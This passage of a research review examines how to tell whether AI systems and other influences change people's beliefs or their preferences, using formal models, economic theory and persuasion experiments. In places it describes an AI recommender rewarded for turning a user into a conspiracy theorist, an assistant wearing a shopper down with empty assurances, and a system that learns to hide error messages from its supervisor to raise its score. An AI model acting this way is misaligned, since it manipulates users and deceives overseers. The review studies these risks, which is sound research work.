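$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the score a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to a step in which action $a$ takes the world from $s$ to $s'$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ changes the world state from $s$ to $s'$ and the person's cognitive state from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. One action can therefore help the person, change what they count as help, or both.

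Carroll and colleagues deliberately combine beliefs and preferences in the cognitive state. They define someone's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer from that person's feedback at that moment, and existing techniques tend to interpret errors as preferences. For instance, a technique that assumes people act on full information may infer that a bad chess player is trying to lose. The researchers thought it would be misleading to call the output of such a technique a preference.

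They also think a change in belief generally shouldn't count as a change in reward. If someone judges an AI system differently only because they have learned something about the world, "it seems strange" to say that their reward function has changed. The researchers lean the same way on satiation, as when a person who has just had breakfast doesn't want another. But their model allows for either treatment. A change in belief doesn't count as a change in reward if the learning technique can separate beliefs from preferences; otherwise, the two stay mixed together in $\theta$. The researchers think it is important to model beliefs separately, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate preferences from everything else.

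This is reasonable for their main argument that training can reward an AI system for changing how people judge it, since that can happen whether the change is in belief or in preference. It becomes a limitation when someone uses the model to decide which changes to prevent.

### Bob and Diana

The limitation shows up in a pair of examples from the same work. Bob uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then does nothing he goes back to how he was. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. The nudge gives her energy, and without it she stays tired. Both examples use these rewards:

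| Who is judging | The AI acts | The AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was, or tired Diana | -100 | 10 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist, or energised Diana | 100 | -100 |

If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at each of three steps, he gives the first step a reward of −100 and the other two 100 each, for a total of 100. If it does nothing, he gives 10 at each step, for a total of 30. A system that maximizes the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each step will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. A recommender trained on long-run clicks adds up rewards in roughly this way.

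By Bob's original standards, three rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −300 and doing nothing is worth 30. By the standards he holds as a conspiracy theorist, the three rounds are worth 300 and doing nothing is worth −300. No policy is best by both standards, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

Diana's case has the same numbers and the same transitions. Yet many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no rule that looks only at the mathematics can get both cases right, because the mathematics is identical. (Carroll and colleagues don't insist on this verdict. They point out that nudging a tired person who has asked to be left alone may be paternalistic.)

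Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on the model leaving out something that matters, but they think it will be very hard in practice to include everything morally relevant in a model, particularly if it has to come from people's feedback.

Beliefs are among the things left out, and including them would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Bob presumably wants more conspiracy videos because he now thinks they are true, so much of his change is a change in belief. Diana may have known all along that she'd be glad of the exercise, in which case the nudge changed her energy and mood but hardly changed her beliefs.

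But a rule that allowed only changes in belief would get both cases backwards, letting the system turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and stopping the trainer from nudging Diana. The problem with Bob's new beliefs is that they are poorly supported. Suppose the system had instead shown him careful reporting on a real cover-up, which he hated at first and then wanted more of. The numbers could be the same, and a belief would again have changed, so a model has to include Bob's evidence as well as his beliefs to distinguish the two cases. Diana's case depends on a meta-preference, which is whether she wants to be a person who gets nudged.

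### Liking, disliking and layers

Psychologists often use "preference" to mean something broader than a ranking. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define it as any mental process, conscious or not, that "brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something". They wanted the definition to cover habits, emotions and automatic reactions as well as considered choices, because AI systems can affect all of these.

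They start from a distinction much like the one between belief and desire, and they class preferences with desires, which excludes beliefs. But they also borrow from a psychological model of behaviour that divides motivation into automatic and reflective parts, and the reflective part includes beliefs about the consequences of one's actions. Because they count motivation as preference, their concept of preference ends up including those beliefs.

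The shopper's new belief that B will last leads the shopper to like B, so a literal reading of the definition would make that belief part of a preference. In their causal diagram, preference also changes in response to behaviour, the surroundings in which people choose, and "capability", which includes knowledge. The test results could therefore count as both a cause of the shopper's new preference and part of it. The definition is useful for noticing influences that a study of deliberate choices would miss, but not for deciding whether an influence worked by informing someone.

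Kanwal and Tran make a cleaner separation in Constructive Alignment, their proposal that designers should govern how AI systems change people's preferences over time. They divide preferences into four layers. Short-term wants are urges for comfort or pleasure. Instrumental goals are preferences for actions as means to an outcome. Identity covers lasting commitments and plans, and values are the most abstract, such as security or benevolence. Their model then has separate variables for the world $x$, the preferences $\theta$ and the person's beliefs about the world $b$. All three can change at each step, with probability

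$$P(x', \theta', b' \mid x, \theta, b, a, m)$$

A prime marks the value at the next step, $a$ is what the AI system does, and $m$ is how its designers have set up the interaction, such as the way it frames options. (In a DR-MDP $\theta$ includes beliefs, but here it doesn't.)

Beliefs and preferences are also subject to different limits. "Bounded influence" caps how far and how fast a system may move $\theta$ from where it would have gone under some baseline. "Epistemic integrity" requires that the factual errors affecting a person's preferences not be expected to grow. Test results would usually satisfy epistemic integrity, while pictures that convey no information would count against the cap on influence.

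That looks like the right result, but it depends on what $\theta$ includes. Instrumental goals are derived preferences, so they change when beliefs change. If $\theta$ includes the shopper's liking for B as a way of getting good coffee, the test results change $\theta$ and use up some of the influence the system is allowed.

Kanwal and Tran mention a way of measuring influence that could avoid this, which is to compare what a person would choose before and after it in a fixed decision context. Elsewhere in the paper, the decision context includes the person's beliefs. If we hold the estimated chance that B lasts at 0.4, the shopper who read the tests would still choose A, by 6 to 4, so their fundamental preferences haven't changed. The shopper who saw the pictures would choose B, by 8 to 6. This method handles the coffee-maker example better than anything else in these models, though Kanwal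 and Tran don't draw attention to it.

Epistemic integrity has a similar gap, because it concerns error rather than reasons. Suppose the assistant's empty assurances raise the shopper's estimate from 0.4 to 0.8, and B does last. The shopper has moved closer to the truth without good grounds. Whether this breaks the rule depends on whether we measure error against the facts or against what the evidence supported. Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open, along with the baseline, the caps and the representation of the layers. They call the formalism a sketch and haven't tested it on real or simulated people.

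### Models that give beliefs their own place

Research on how people supervise AI systems has a more developed treatment of belief. A supervisor often sees only part of what a system did and has to guess the rest. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents the guess by a function $b$, which assigns to each observation $o$ a probability for every course of events $\xi$ that might lie behind it. The supervisor's score is then

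$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{\xi} b(o)(\xi)\, G(\xi)$$

where $G(\xi)$ is how good that course of events really is by the supervisor's standards. This has the same form as expected utility, with beliefs in one factor and values in the other.

Suppose a supervisor sees a clean log from a software installation. They would score a successful installation 10 and a hidden failure 0, and they think there is a 0.9 chance that the log means success, so they give it a 9. If the system learns to hide its error messages better, the score can rise while the supervisor's values stay the same. Lang and colleagues simulated cases much like this one, comparing a learning method that assumes the human sees everything with one that has a correct model of what the human believes. But they wrote those beliefs into the simulation by hand and kept the human's values fixed, so they tested neither method on a person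 whose values were changing.

Economists have gone further by treating a person's tastes as something the person has beliefs about. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who has true tastes $\beta$, which never change, and an estimate of them $\hat\beta$, which the consumer revises after each experience. A firm or platform can't change $\beta$, but it can choose which experiences the consumer has, and this can be enough to keep the consumer mistaken about $\beta$.

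Suppose a shopper thinks a coffee maker is worth 8 to them and a bag of beans 6, when the true values are 4 and 10. If the shop sells the two only as a bundle, the shopper expects a total value of 14 and gets 14. Nothing surprises them, so they go on overrating the machine. If they tried the beans in somebody else's machine, they would soon discover their mistake. Della Lena and colleagues show that a seller who knows a customer's errors can design bundles like this to stop the customer from learning. A seller who doesn't know the errors can still slow learning down by promoting goods that are already popular and that people already consume together.

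So a person can have only accurate experiences and still be kept in error, which means we can't judge influence just by checking whether each item shown is true. But the model can't represent a real change in taste. If pictures raise the value of a lasting B from 10 to 20, in the model that increase has to be a mistake, which the shopper will discover when they get the machine home. The model leaves out the possibility that they really do enjoy it twice as much.

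*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) makes a similar assumption about shoppers who talk to an AI agent. Each simulated shopper has an ideal item but at first knows their preferences about only a few of its features. A question is enough to bring out a preference about price. Other preferences need examples, and some need an explanation, such as what a boot's tread depth does on a steep path. The researchers checked these categories with 25 people in an imaginary search for a sweater. When people were unsure about a feature, they went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

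In this model, the agent can't mislead the shopper, though it can teach too little, because any preference the shopper forms is defined as the one that fits their ideal item. The human study can't confirm that people's preferences would fit in this way, because it counted a preference as formed if the participant wrote one down. A slanted explanation might have led people to write one down just as often.

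*Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that personalised systems keep explicit estimates of a user's beliefs, goals, emotions and knowledge, treat the user's observed preferences as evidence for these, and retain rival explanations of the same behaviour. When the shopper buys B, the system could record two possible explanations, that the shopper thinks B will last and that they have come to love the look of it. The recommenders of 2022 lacked this kind of record, but a system that had it would still need some way to find out which explanation is true.

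### What real users expect to like

Researchers can find out what people believe by asking them. The best data of this kind come from MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) followed more than 1,000 of its users for six months. For each user, they took the 750 films the site would have recommended most highly and split them at random into three groups. The site recommended films from the first group. It didn't recommend films from the second, but the researchers asked users how much they expected to like them, which at least brought the films to mind. They did neither for the third group.

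Users later watched 1.2% of the films they had neither been asked about nor recommended, about 1.4% of those they had only been asked about, and about 3% of those the site recommended. So recommendations did much more than bring films to people's attention. When users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation also made them surer and moved their expectation towards the site's predicted rating for them. Some of this change came from users looking the film up, since recommendations made them several times more likely to open its details page.

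This is good evidence that recommenders change choices partly through beliefs. It is less clear whether they do so by giving people reasons. A predicted rating is evidence if the predictions are good, but it may also act as an anchor, pulling people's answers towards it whether or not it is accurate. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024), a larger set of answers, allows a rough check. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 551 cases from it in which someone had stated an expectation and rated the film at least a day later. The expectations had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions.

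People who moved towards the site's prediction were therefore often moving towards a worse forecaster than themselves. This could still be reasonable, because a weak forecast can contain something the user didn't know. The sample is also unusual, because users ignored 98.8% of the requests for an expectation and could rate only films they had chosen to watch.

People might simply rate films the way they said they would. Chen and colleagues checked this with films that users had rated years before and later reported as unseen. The users' new expectations had a correlation of 0.67 with their old ratings, which the expectations can't have influenced because the ratings came first.

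Even so, people's expectations about their own enjoyment are hard to use for separating learning from a change in taste, because they are beliefs about a preference and change when the preference does. If months of recommendations gave someone a taste for westerns, they would correctly expect to enjoy the next western more than they used to. In the data, they would look like someone who had found out that they had liked westerns all along.

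## How can data show whether beliefs or preferences changed?

Purchase records alone can't show whether beliefs or preferences changed. Coffee maker B is worth 8 to the shopper who read the durability tests (0.8 × 10) and also 8 to the shopper who spent weeks looking at pictures (0.4 × 20), so both buy it. Recording more purchases like these wouldn't show how many customers had learned anything. To find out, researchers have to look at other choices, or at something besides choices, and either way they have to assume something about how people decide.

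### What a bet reveals

Suppose the shop offers each shopper a small cash prize and lets them choose whether to win it if B lasts or if a coin lands heads. The shopper who read the tests should bet on B, since 0.8 is more than the coin's 0.5, while the shopper who saw the pictures, at 0.4, should bet on the coin. The prize has nothing to do with coffee, so the choice depends on the shopper's estimate and not on how much they like B. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice around this idea, in which a person's choices among bets reveal both their probabilities and their utilities.

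The method assumes that the prize is worth the same to the shopper whether B lasts or breaks. That seems safe for a small cash prize and a coffee maker. It's less safe for a bet that pays only if the person falls seriously ill, since someone who turns it down may think illness unlikely, or may expect to have little use for money in hospital. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, where a "state" is one way the world might turn out.

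The trouble is visible in the formula. Let $p(s)$ be the person's probability for state $s$, and $u(x, s)$ the utility of outcome $x$ in that state. Pick any other positive probabilities $q(s)$ and define new utilities by

$$v(x, s) = \frac{p(s)\, u(x, s)}{q(s)}$$

Multiplying $v(x, s)$ by $q(s)$ gives back $p(s)\,u(x, s)$, so someone with $q$ and $v$ gives every option the same expected utility as someone with $p$ and $u$, and makes the same choices. For example, the shopper who read the tests gives B a 0.8 chance of lasting, values a lasting B at 10, and values A at 6 whether or not B would have lasted. We could equally describe them as giving B a 0.4 chance, valuing a lasting B at 20, and valuing A at 12 if B would have lasted and at 2 if it would have broken. A is then worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 and B is worth 8, just as before. We reject the second description because it would be bizarre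 to care that much about the fate of a machine one didn't buy, but no choice the shopper makes could refute it.

One solution is to ask what the person would choose under odds they don't actually believe. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) shows how to derive probabilities and utilities together when utility depends on the state. The method requires the person's actual preferences to be consistent with those they would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities. A researcher might ask, "What would you choose if B had exactly an even chance of lasting?" Because the question sets the probability, the researcher can learn about the utility from the answer. The coin toss that only the shopper who saw the pictures would accept is an example of such a question.

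The drawback is that some of the data now consist of what people say they would do. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the 1983 system also depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical probabilities and so does not guarantee a unique answer, although a system that Karni and Schmeidler designed in 1981 does.

### People who choose badly

All of this takes for granted that the person chooses rationally. Without that assumption the position is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function $R$, which says what they want, and a "planner" $p$, which turns what they want into behaviour $\pi$:

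$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains all of the person's good reasoning and all of their biases. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces any given behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward function. So an observer who knew everything a person would do in every situation still could not rule out any reward function.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. Among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour are that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, that they want nothing and follow a fixed rule, and that they want the opposite of everything they do and always act against their own wants. Any sensible explanation can also be turned into another, about equally simple, by reversing both the wants and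 the reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the three silly ones. Their arguments for this are informal, but it seems very likely to be right.

They conclude that we instead need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People make these assumptions about each other all the time. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a post on the same problem, gives the example of a customer who keeps going back to a restaurant for its Sichuan hot pot. This is good evidence that they like hot pot, unless they go because they owe money to the mobster who owns the place. Another example in the post is an AI system that knows a person would refuse heroin if asked today but would ask for more after taking it. Someone who has never enjoyed strawberries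 could show the same pattern with them. Most of us would let the system talk a person into trying strawberries, but we have to supply that judgement ourselves because the behaviour is the same in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply their scheme to advertising. When someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, they may now want it and be rationally getting what they want, or their preferences may be unchanged and the advertisement may have overridden them. If we assume the second, we can measure the override as regret, the value lost by not making the best choice. By their original utilities, the shopper who saw the pictures loses 6 − 4 = 2 by buying B, and the shopper who read the tests loses nothing. This result is right, but it depends on our assumption that the original utilities are the real ones. The definition of overriding also lacks a neutral starting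 point, so a shop that leaves a customer's bad habits unchanged counts as overriding their preferences.

The theorem concerns behaviour interpreted with no assumptions, and fairly modest assumptions can make the task feasible. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and treats their preferences as how they trade off one kind of mistake against the other. It gives conditions under which an observer can recover that trade-off, even from someone who doesn't decide optimally, and finds that this is easier when the decisions are more uncertain.

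The coffee maker example shows roughly why. If every machine were almost certain to last or almost certain to break, both shoppers would make the same choices. With machines of moderate reliability, one shopper starts buying when the chance of lasting is 0.6 and the other when it is 0.3, and these thresholds correspond to utilities of 10 and 20. But the observer can identify the thresholds only by knowing what chance each shopper assigned to each machine.

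### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

An observer who doesn't know a person's beliefs can try to infer them along with the person's preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that does this for an imaginary person walking around a small town to find lunch. The program represents many possible people, each with their own utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, and weakness for temptation. It calculates how probable the observed route would be for each possible person, then uses Bayes' theorem to find which are most plausible.

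In one example, the person takes a longer route than necessary and ends up at a vegetarian café. They may have been avoiding a donut shop that would have tempted them, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program keeps both explanations. It infers that the person probably likes noodles if they were sure the noodle shop was open, but draws no conclusion about noodles from the route if they knew it was closed.

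Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. They asked 40 people to explain this route and 31 to explain another, and in both cases the program's three most plausible explanations matched the people's. Another 50 people saw someone choose donuts twice and the café once, and 54% inferred that the person preferred the café and had given in to temptation. The program gave this explanation a probability of 0.59. It is encouraging that the program's inferences about other people resemble human ones, but the comparison can't show whether they are correct, because the walker was imaginary and had no true preferences to check against.

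Four assumptions do most of the work. The person is more likely to take an action the higher its expected utility, with

$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha\, EU(a)}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means fewer random mistakes. They revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Their utilities stay fixed. And before seeing any behaviour, the program treats all values within certain limits as equally likely. Together these exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planners.

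They don't separate the two coffee-maker shoppers. The formula gives a purchase of B the same probability at 0.8 and 10 as at 0.4 and 20, since both make B worth 8, so one sale wouldn't let the program rule out either. The program would also give the wrong result for the shopper whom an assistant had worn down with empty assurances. Those assurances wouldn't persuade someone who follows Bayes' theorem to buy B, so the program would have to attribute the purchase to something else, perhaps a liking for B that the shopper doesn't have.

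### Asking people what they believe

The most direct remedy is to ask the shoppers how likely they think B is to last. Economists have developed a method for this called the information-provision experiment. Researchers ask people what they believe, give a random half of them a true piece of information, then ask again and observe what they choose. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews dozens of these experiments, on subjects from inflation to vaccines. The MovieLens experiment on film recommendations measured beliefs about an AI system's suggestions in a similar way, and researchers now use similar methods to study persuasive chatbots.

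To see how far people moved towards the information, researchers often estimate

$$\text{Updating}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, T_i \times \text{Gap}_i + \beta_2\, T_i + \beta_3\, \text{Gap}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if person $i$ received the information and 0 if not, $\text{Gap}_i$ is the difference between the information and what they believed before, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what the other terms don't explain. The learning rate, $\beta_1$, is the share of the gap that the information closed, beyond any movement among people who didn't receive it. Suppose shoppers think that B has a 0.4 chance of lasting, and a laboratory reports 0.9. If shoppers who see the report move to 0.8 and those who don't move to 0.45, the information has closed 0.35 of a gap of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.7. Real rates are often lower. In a study of house prices by Armona, Fuster and Zafar, cited by Haaland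 and colleagues, people closed 18% of the gap at once and 13% after two months.

Once researchers have measured beliefs, they can check whether the choice changed by as much as the change in belief would explain. If a lasting B is worth 10, a rise of 0.4 in the estimated probability that B will last should add 4 to B's value. If it adds 8, something besides the belief has changed.

Priming, where the information merely brings a topic to mind, can also be mistaken for learning. Haaland and colleagues recommend asking both groups for their beliefs at the start, so that everyone has thought about the topic, and repeating the questions weeks later, when priming should have worn off. Better still, researchers can give the two groups different true information, such as two professional forecasts that disagree.

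The other is experimenter demand, where participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. Haaland and Roth dealt with this by disguising a follow-up survey as an unrelated study. A market research company sent a generic invitation, the consent form was different, and the survey opened with questions on other subjects. Researchers can also attach real money to the choice, or tell some participants what answer they expect and measure how far their answers shift. The shift is usually modest, although it may be larger on sensitive topics.

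Cross-learning is harder to prevent. People who learn one thing often infer another. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, information about inflation also changed people's expectations about economic growth. Similarly, a shopper who reads that coffee machine B is durable may conclude that it also makes better coffee. If the researcher asked only about durability, the effect of this second belief would look like a change in preference.

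### Correcting the belief

If a choice rests on a belief, it should change back when the belief does. The correction test uses this. A researcher corrects the belief that an influence created and sees whether the changed choice reverts. Here is what should happen to the value of B when shoppers learn that its chance of lasting is really 0.4:

| What the shopper experienced | Value before the correction | Value after it |
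|---|---|---|
| Durability tests | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Repeated empty assurances | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Pictures | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Tests and pictures | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |

A is worth 6, so the shoppers who relied on tests or assurances go back to A, and the shopper who saw the pictures keeps wanting B. The test shows whether a belief was responsible, but not whether the person had any reason for the belief. It can also miss the effect of a belief. The shopper who saw both tests and pictures buys B before and after the correction, although B has lost half its value to them, so it's better to measure how much people would pay than whether they buy. If the durability tests were genuine, 0.4 isn't the true chance, and an honest researcher could only ask the shopper to suppose that it was.

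Real people don't fit the table neatly. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative information about politicians kept affecting attitudes after a correction had discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson's earlier dissertation, also titled *Belief Echoes* (2014), reports that this happens even when people fully believe the correction.

The false claim may have changed some people's preferences directly, but others may have formed a new belief. The dissertation describes an "affective" echo, a largely unconscious process in which the accusation makes a stronger impression than its retraction. It also describes a "cognitive" echo, in which a person accepts that the claim was false but reasons that a politician who attracts such claims has probably done something else wrong. Correcting the original claim doesn't address this second belief,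 which may even be reasonable.

Corrections can also overshoot. In *Beliefs Don't Always Persevere*, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013) ran three experiments with false *positive* information about politicians. They found what they call a punishment effect, in which discrediting the information left people with a worse opinion of the politician. A shopper who learns that the assistant exaggerated may similarly rate B below 4, out of annoyance or caution. So a choice that reverts after a correction isn't conclusive either, because the correction itself influences the choice.

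#### Corrected facts and unchanged votes

*Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics* (Barrera, Guriev and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment of this kind from the 2017 French presidential campaign. The researchers randomly assigned 2,480 voters to four groups. The first group read misleading statements about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, the second read official figures on the same points, the third read the statements followed by the figures, and the fourth read nothing.

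In the group that read nothing, 37.3% intended to vote for Le Pen. Reading her statements raised this by about 5 percentage points, and by just as much when the official figures followed. Yet people learned from the figures. Only 16% of those who read nothing knew the share of men among refugees crossing the Mediterranean, and reading both the statements and the figures raised the percentage who knew it by 31 points.

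Taken at face value, this is a failed correction test, and it suggests that the statements didn't win votes by misinforming people about the numbers. Barrera and colleagues suggest that both the statements and the figures made immigration more salient, meaning more prominent in voters' minds, and that this helped the candidate most associated with it. Consistent with this, the official figures alone didn't reduce her vote. In 2018 they argued that salience was the main channel, but in the 2020 journal version they say more cautiously that it could explain at least part of the effect.

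But the correction was incomplete. Around half of the people who read both texts still got the share of men wrong. People who read both were also 7 percentage points more likely than the group that read nothing to think that refugees come for economic reasons, which was Le Pen's conclusion. Among those who read only her statements, the difference was 13 points. So a belief that the speech had created partly remained, and it may have been winning her votes.

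In November 2015, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues showed Americans four false and four true statements that Donald Trump had made, then explained which were which (*Processing political misinformation*, 2017). Among the 1,550 Democrats and Republicans whose answers they analysed, Trump's Republican supporters believed the false statements much less after the corrections, but here too, their intention to vote for him barely changed. After a week, some of the false beliefs had returned.

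This is weaker evidence about influence than it looks. Those supporters already liked Trump when the experiment began, and there's no reason to think these four statements were why. Correcting a belief can undo a choice only if the choice depended on that belief. Swire and colleagues also corrected the statements for every participant, so they had no uncorrected group to show how much voting intentions would have changed anyway. The same caution applies to Bob, whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist. If he gave up one theory but kept watching the videos, he might have acquired a taste for them, or he might still believe the other theories.

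### Comparing people who already know

Researchers can sometimes compare people who already know the facts with people who don't, instead of informing anyone. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues used American households' shopping records to see who pays extra for brand-name headache pills when the store brand contains the same active ingredient. The average shopper bought the national brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists. If knowledge is the only important difference between the two groups, most of the average shopper's preference for the brand is a derived preference, based on a mistaken belief that the pills are better.

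Chefs bought national brands of staples such as salt and sugar 12 percentage points less often than similar people who weren't chefs. But for most food and drink, the researchers concluded from the same comparison that misinformation explains much less of what people pay for a brand. Perhaps people do prefer the branded version, whether because of its taste or because of years of advertising.

However, pharmacists were not randomly assigned to their profession. They may be less anxious about headaches than other people, or years of working in a pharmacy may have made packaging less appealing to them. Either would make them buy fewer brand-name products even if their beliefs were the same as other people's.

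Ackerberg, in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising* (2001), used household records of purchases and exposure to television advertisements to compare how advertisements for a newly launched yogurt affected people who had and hadn't bought it before. Advertisements that inform people should mainly affect those who have never tried the product, since the others already know what it's like. Advertisements that give the product an attractive image should affect both groups. The advertisements mainly affected people who hadn't yet bought the yogurt, so Ackerberg concluded that their main effect was to inform.

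The inference assumes that image advertising influences everyone equally, which is doubtful. A glamorous advertisement may influence people who have never tasted a product much more than people who eat it every morning. Experienced buyers also chose to buy the product, so they may differ from inexperienced consumers in other ways.

### Varying content that carries no information

Another approach is to hold the facts fixed and vary how they are presented. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues did this with a South African lender in *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010). The lender sent letters offering loans to more than 50,000 former clients, and the researchers randomly varied both the interest rate and the design of the letter. This let them express the effect of the design as an equivalent change in the interest rate. Including a photograph of an attractive woman raised demand by about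 as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter. Showing fewer examples of possible loans had a similar effect, as did not suggesting a particular use for the money.

A photograph gives no information about the terms of a loan, so this is some of the best evidence that content can change an important financial decision without giving people a reason. But it doesn't show that the clients came to value loans more. The photograph may have just got them to read the letter and learn the terms, or it may have led them to believe that the lender was friendly. The researchers also tried many features and found it hard to predict which would matter, so the size of any one effect calls for some caution.

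Developers could quite easily run this design on an AI shopping assistant by keeping the facts in its answers the same and varying the warmth, the pictures or the number of repetitions. They would still need to ask customers what they believed afterwards.

### Splitting an effect into parts

Mediation analysis tries to say how much of an influence passed through belief. Let $T$ be 1 if a person experienced the influence and 0 if not. Let $M(T)$ be the belief they would then hold, and $Y(T, M)$ the value they would put on the product. The average total effect divides into two parts:

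$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))]}_{\text{through the measured belief}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))]}_{\text{the remainder}}$$

For the shopper who saw both tests and pictures, B rose from 4 to 16, a total effect of 12. If we change the utility first, belief accounts for 0.8 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 8 and the remainder is 0.4 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 4. If we change the belief first, belief accounts for 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the remainder is 8. Both splits are valid, because belief and utility are multiplied together and part of the effect depends on both changes. A researcher who reports a single percentage should therefore say which order they used.

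A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe $Y(1, M(0))$, the value that B would have for someone who experienced the influence but kept their old belief. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing people who hold different beliefs, and those people differ in other ways. Suppose that

$$M = aT + U, \qquad Y = bM + c\,T + d\,U$$

Here $a$ is how far the influence raises the estimate that B will last, $b$ is how much that estimate adds to B's value, and $c$ is the effect that bypasses belief. $U$ is something the researcher hasn't measured, such as an old fondness for the brand, which makes a shopper more optimistic about B and also, through $d$, makes them like it more. Substituting $U = M - aT$ gives

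$$Y = (b + d)\,M + (c - ad)\,T$$

A standard regression of value on belief and influence will give these coefficients instead of $b$ and $c$. Suppose $a$ is 0.2, $b$ is 10, $c$ is 2 and $d$ is 10. Then 2 points of the effect pass through belief and 2 bypass it, but the regression estimates are 0.2 × 20 = 4 points through belief and 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0 bypassing it. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the influence had worked entirely by changing beliefs. Assigning the influence at random doesn't fix this, because the beliefs themselves are not randomly assigned.

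The bias can also go the other way. Barrera and colleagues found that, among voters with the same factual beliefs, those who had read the official figures were more likely to support Le Pen, and they took this as a sign that the figures had made immigration more salient. But hostility to immigration plausibly makes people both overestimate its problems and vote for her. The figures reduced false beliefs, so $a$ is negative here and $-ad$ is positive, and the regression could show extra support for Le Pen even if salience had no effect. Measuring beliefs carelessly or leaving some out of the survey also inflates the remainder. Because the remainder includes everything the measured beliefs don't explain, it is a poor measure of changed preferences.

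Researchers can avoid much of this by assigning the information and the suspected non-rational influence separately. One group of shoppers would see neither the tests nor the pictures, one only the tests, one only the pictures, and one both, and B would be worth 4, 8, 8 and 16 to them, respectively. Among shoppers who hadn't seen the pictures, raising the estimated probability that B will last by 0.4 adds 4 to B's value, which implies that a lasting B is worth 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10. Among those who had, the same increase adds 8, which implies 20. This difference would indicate that the pictures changed the shoppers' utility, provided the tests moved the estimate equally in both groups and changed no other belief.

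## When a conversation with an AI changes someone's mind, how much of the change is due to information?

Information probably accounts for a large part of the change, though nobody has measured the share. In most of the experiments, people change their minds more when the AI makes more factual claims, and instructing it to appeal to values instead works less well. But false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, and a shopping assistant can more than double how often people choose books that researchers picked at random to promote. People often respond to what looks like evidence, whether or not they learn something from it.

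The conclusions researchers can draw from an experiment depend on the questions they ask. "How likely is it that this theory is true?" measures a factual belief, whereas "Do you agree that the government should do this?" measures an attitude. An attitude can change because someone learns what a policy would do, or because they come to care more about one of its effects. Votes, donations and purchases can also change for either reason.

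### Beliefs about conspiracy theories

The best-known experiment measured a factual belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. That could be sensible, since learning that one conspiracy theory is badly supported is some reason to doubt others, or the conversation may just have put people in a sceptical mood.

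Things other than evidence might also change someone's mind, such as deference to a machine they think is neutral. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* provides evidence against that explanation. In its experiment with 955 people, belief fell even when participants thought they were talking to a person. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversation with 1,297 participants, and belief still fell in most of them.

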